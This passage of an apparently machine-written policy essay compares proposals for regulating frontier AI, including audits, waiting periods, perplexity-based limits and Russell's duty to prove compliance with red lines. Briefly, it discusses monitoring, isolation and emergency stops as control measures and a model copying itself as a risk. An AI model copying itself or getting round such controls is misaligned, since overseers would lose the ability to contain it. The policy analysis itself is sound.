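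Amodei's November plan would require risk assessments and independent audits, with outside evaluators working inside the companies. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026) adds that the government could block training or releases and that a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

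Unlike a duty of proof, his plan lets a model of unknown danger go ahead unless the government blocks it. The waiting period also ends on schedule, whatever anyone has learned by then. Suppose the new model is already on sale during the wait and handles a trillion requests a year. By the rule of three, 90 days without a violation would support an upper limit of about 12 violations a year, and 60 days a limit of about 18. That is useful evidence about common faults, but weak evidence that the model complies with a red line against self-copying.

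On November 30 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. AIAIAI.FYI summarizes the proposal as a demand that companies "prove" their safety measures, but adequate safeguards can mean isolation, monitoring and an emergency stop, which a company could provide for a model it does not understand.

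The yardstick they suggested for ability is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. It is calculated from the same quantity that developers reduce in the first stage of training:

perplexity = exp(average of −log p(w | t))

A model has a perplexity of 8 if it gives every correct next word a probability of one in eight, and models that predict better have lower perplexity. A limit on perplexity would restrict how well a model predicts rather than what it does. Two models with the same perplexity can behave very differently, because developers shape much of a model's behavior in the second stage of training.

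OpenAI already had a rule of this kind. Its framework, as quoted by the organizers of the Global Call in 2025, required the company to "halt further development" of models with critical cyber abilities until it had specified suitable safeguards. In September 2026 OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra in that category and released it with safeguards it had chosen itself. A developer can meet a condition much more easily when it writes the condition and judges the result itself than when a regulator has to agree that the condition has been met.

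David Sacks, a White House adviser, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture," meaning that companies shape the rules to serve themselves. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) also raises the suspicion that the companies want to protect their market position and block new competitors. The charge fits the plan's audits better than its waiting period. Audits cost a large company a smaller share of its revenue than a new one, while the waiting period mainly burdens whichever company is ahead. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, so a 90-day wait could use up as much as half of that lead.

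Regulatory capture is a poor explanation of Russell's proposal, because a rule that kept language models off the market would hurt OpenAI and Anthropic more than anyone. Critics also accuse campaigners of pretending to want standards when they really want to stop AI, whereas they accuse companies of pretending to want limits while wanting to keep selling it.

*David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) recounts that Sacks had already asked the companies in September why they needed the government's permission to slow down. He had a point, since OpenAI said that month that it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. But a company that slows down alone may lose customers to its rivals, and companies that slow down together may break competition law. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* reports that AI users in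 Florida and California have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google for publicly agreeing to slow down together. A law that applied to all of them would remove both problems.

### Motive and effect

A small new chatbot, trained with 10^23 operations, shows how poorly people's aims predict what their rules would do.

| Proposal | Could a company release the small chatbot? | What would allow a far more capable system? |
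|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues' treaty | Yes, with approval and monitoring | The end of the halt, perhaps after decades |
| The nonprofits' lawsuit | Probably, if the order covers only the most advanced models | Nothing while the order lasts |
| The superintelligence statement | Yes | Consensus and public buy-in, if the system is superintelligent |
| Russell's duty of proof | Only with proof for each red line | The same proof |
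| Amodei's plan | Yes | Assessments, audits and no government block |
| Altman and Brockman's limits | Yes | Adequate safeguards |

Russell says he does not want a ban, but his rule would restrict small chatbots the most. People who openly want a halt would mostly leave those chatbots alone, because they fear systems much more capable than today's. If the law required a formal proof covering the model itself, Russell's rule could remove more kinds of existing products than MIRI's treaty would.

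For far more capable systems, Russell's rule can be less restrictive than the proposal by Scher and colleagues. Russell would allow AI of any ability if its developer could prove that it respects the red lines. Scher and colleagues would also restrict research into other kinds of AI if those seemed likely to lead to superintelligence. Someone who secretly wanted to stop AI would have little reason to prefer Russell's rule, which lets companies continue if they can provide a proof and gives them a reason to fund the research needed to produce one.

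Russell's statements still give critics some grounds for suspicion. In the January 2026 interview he said that the acceptable risk of human extinction would presumably be zero, which is stricter than the limit he suggested in that month's webinar. No test or proof about the physical world can reduce a risk to zero, so a law with a limit of zero would ban every AI system that could conceivably contribute to extinction, including well-founded ones. With a limit of one in 100 million, a narrow system with a good world model might pass.

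Officials' motives matter most when a rule leaves room for judgment. An official who wants a halt can always conclude that safeguards are not "adequate" or that scientists have not reached a "consensus," and one who wants faster progress can conclude the opposite. A program that checks a formal proof returns the same result for both. They could still disagree about the specification and the assumptions, so a legislature worried about hidden motives would have to settle those before any company applied.
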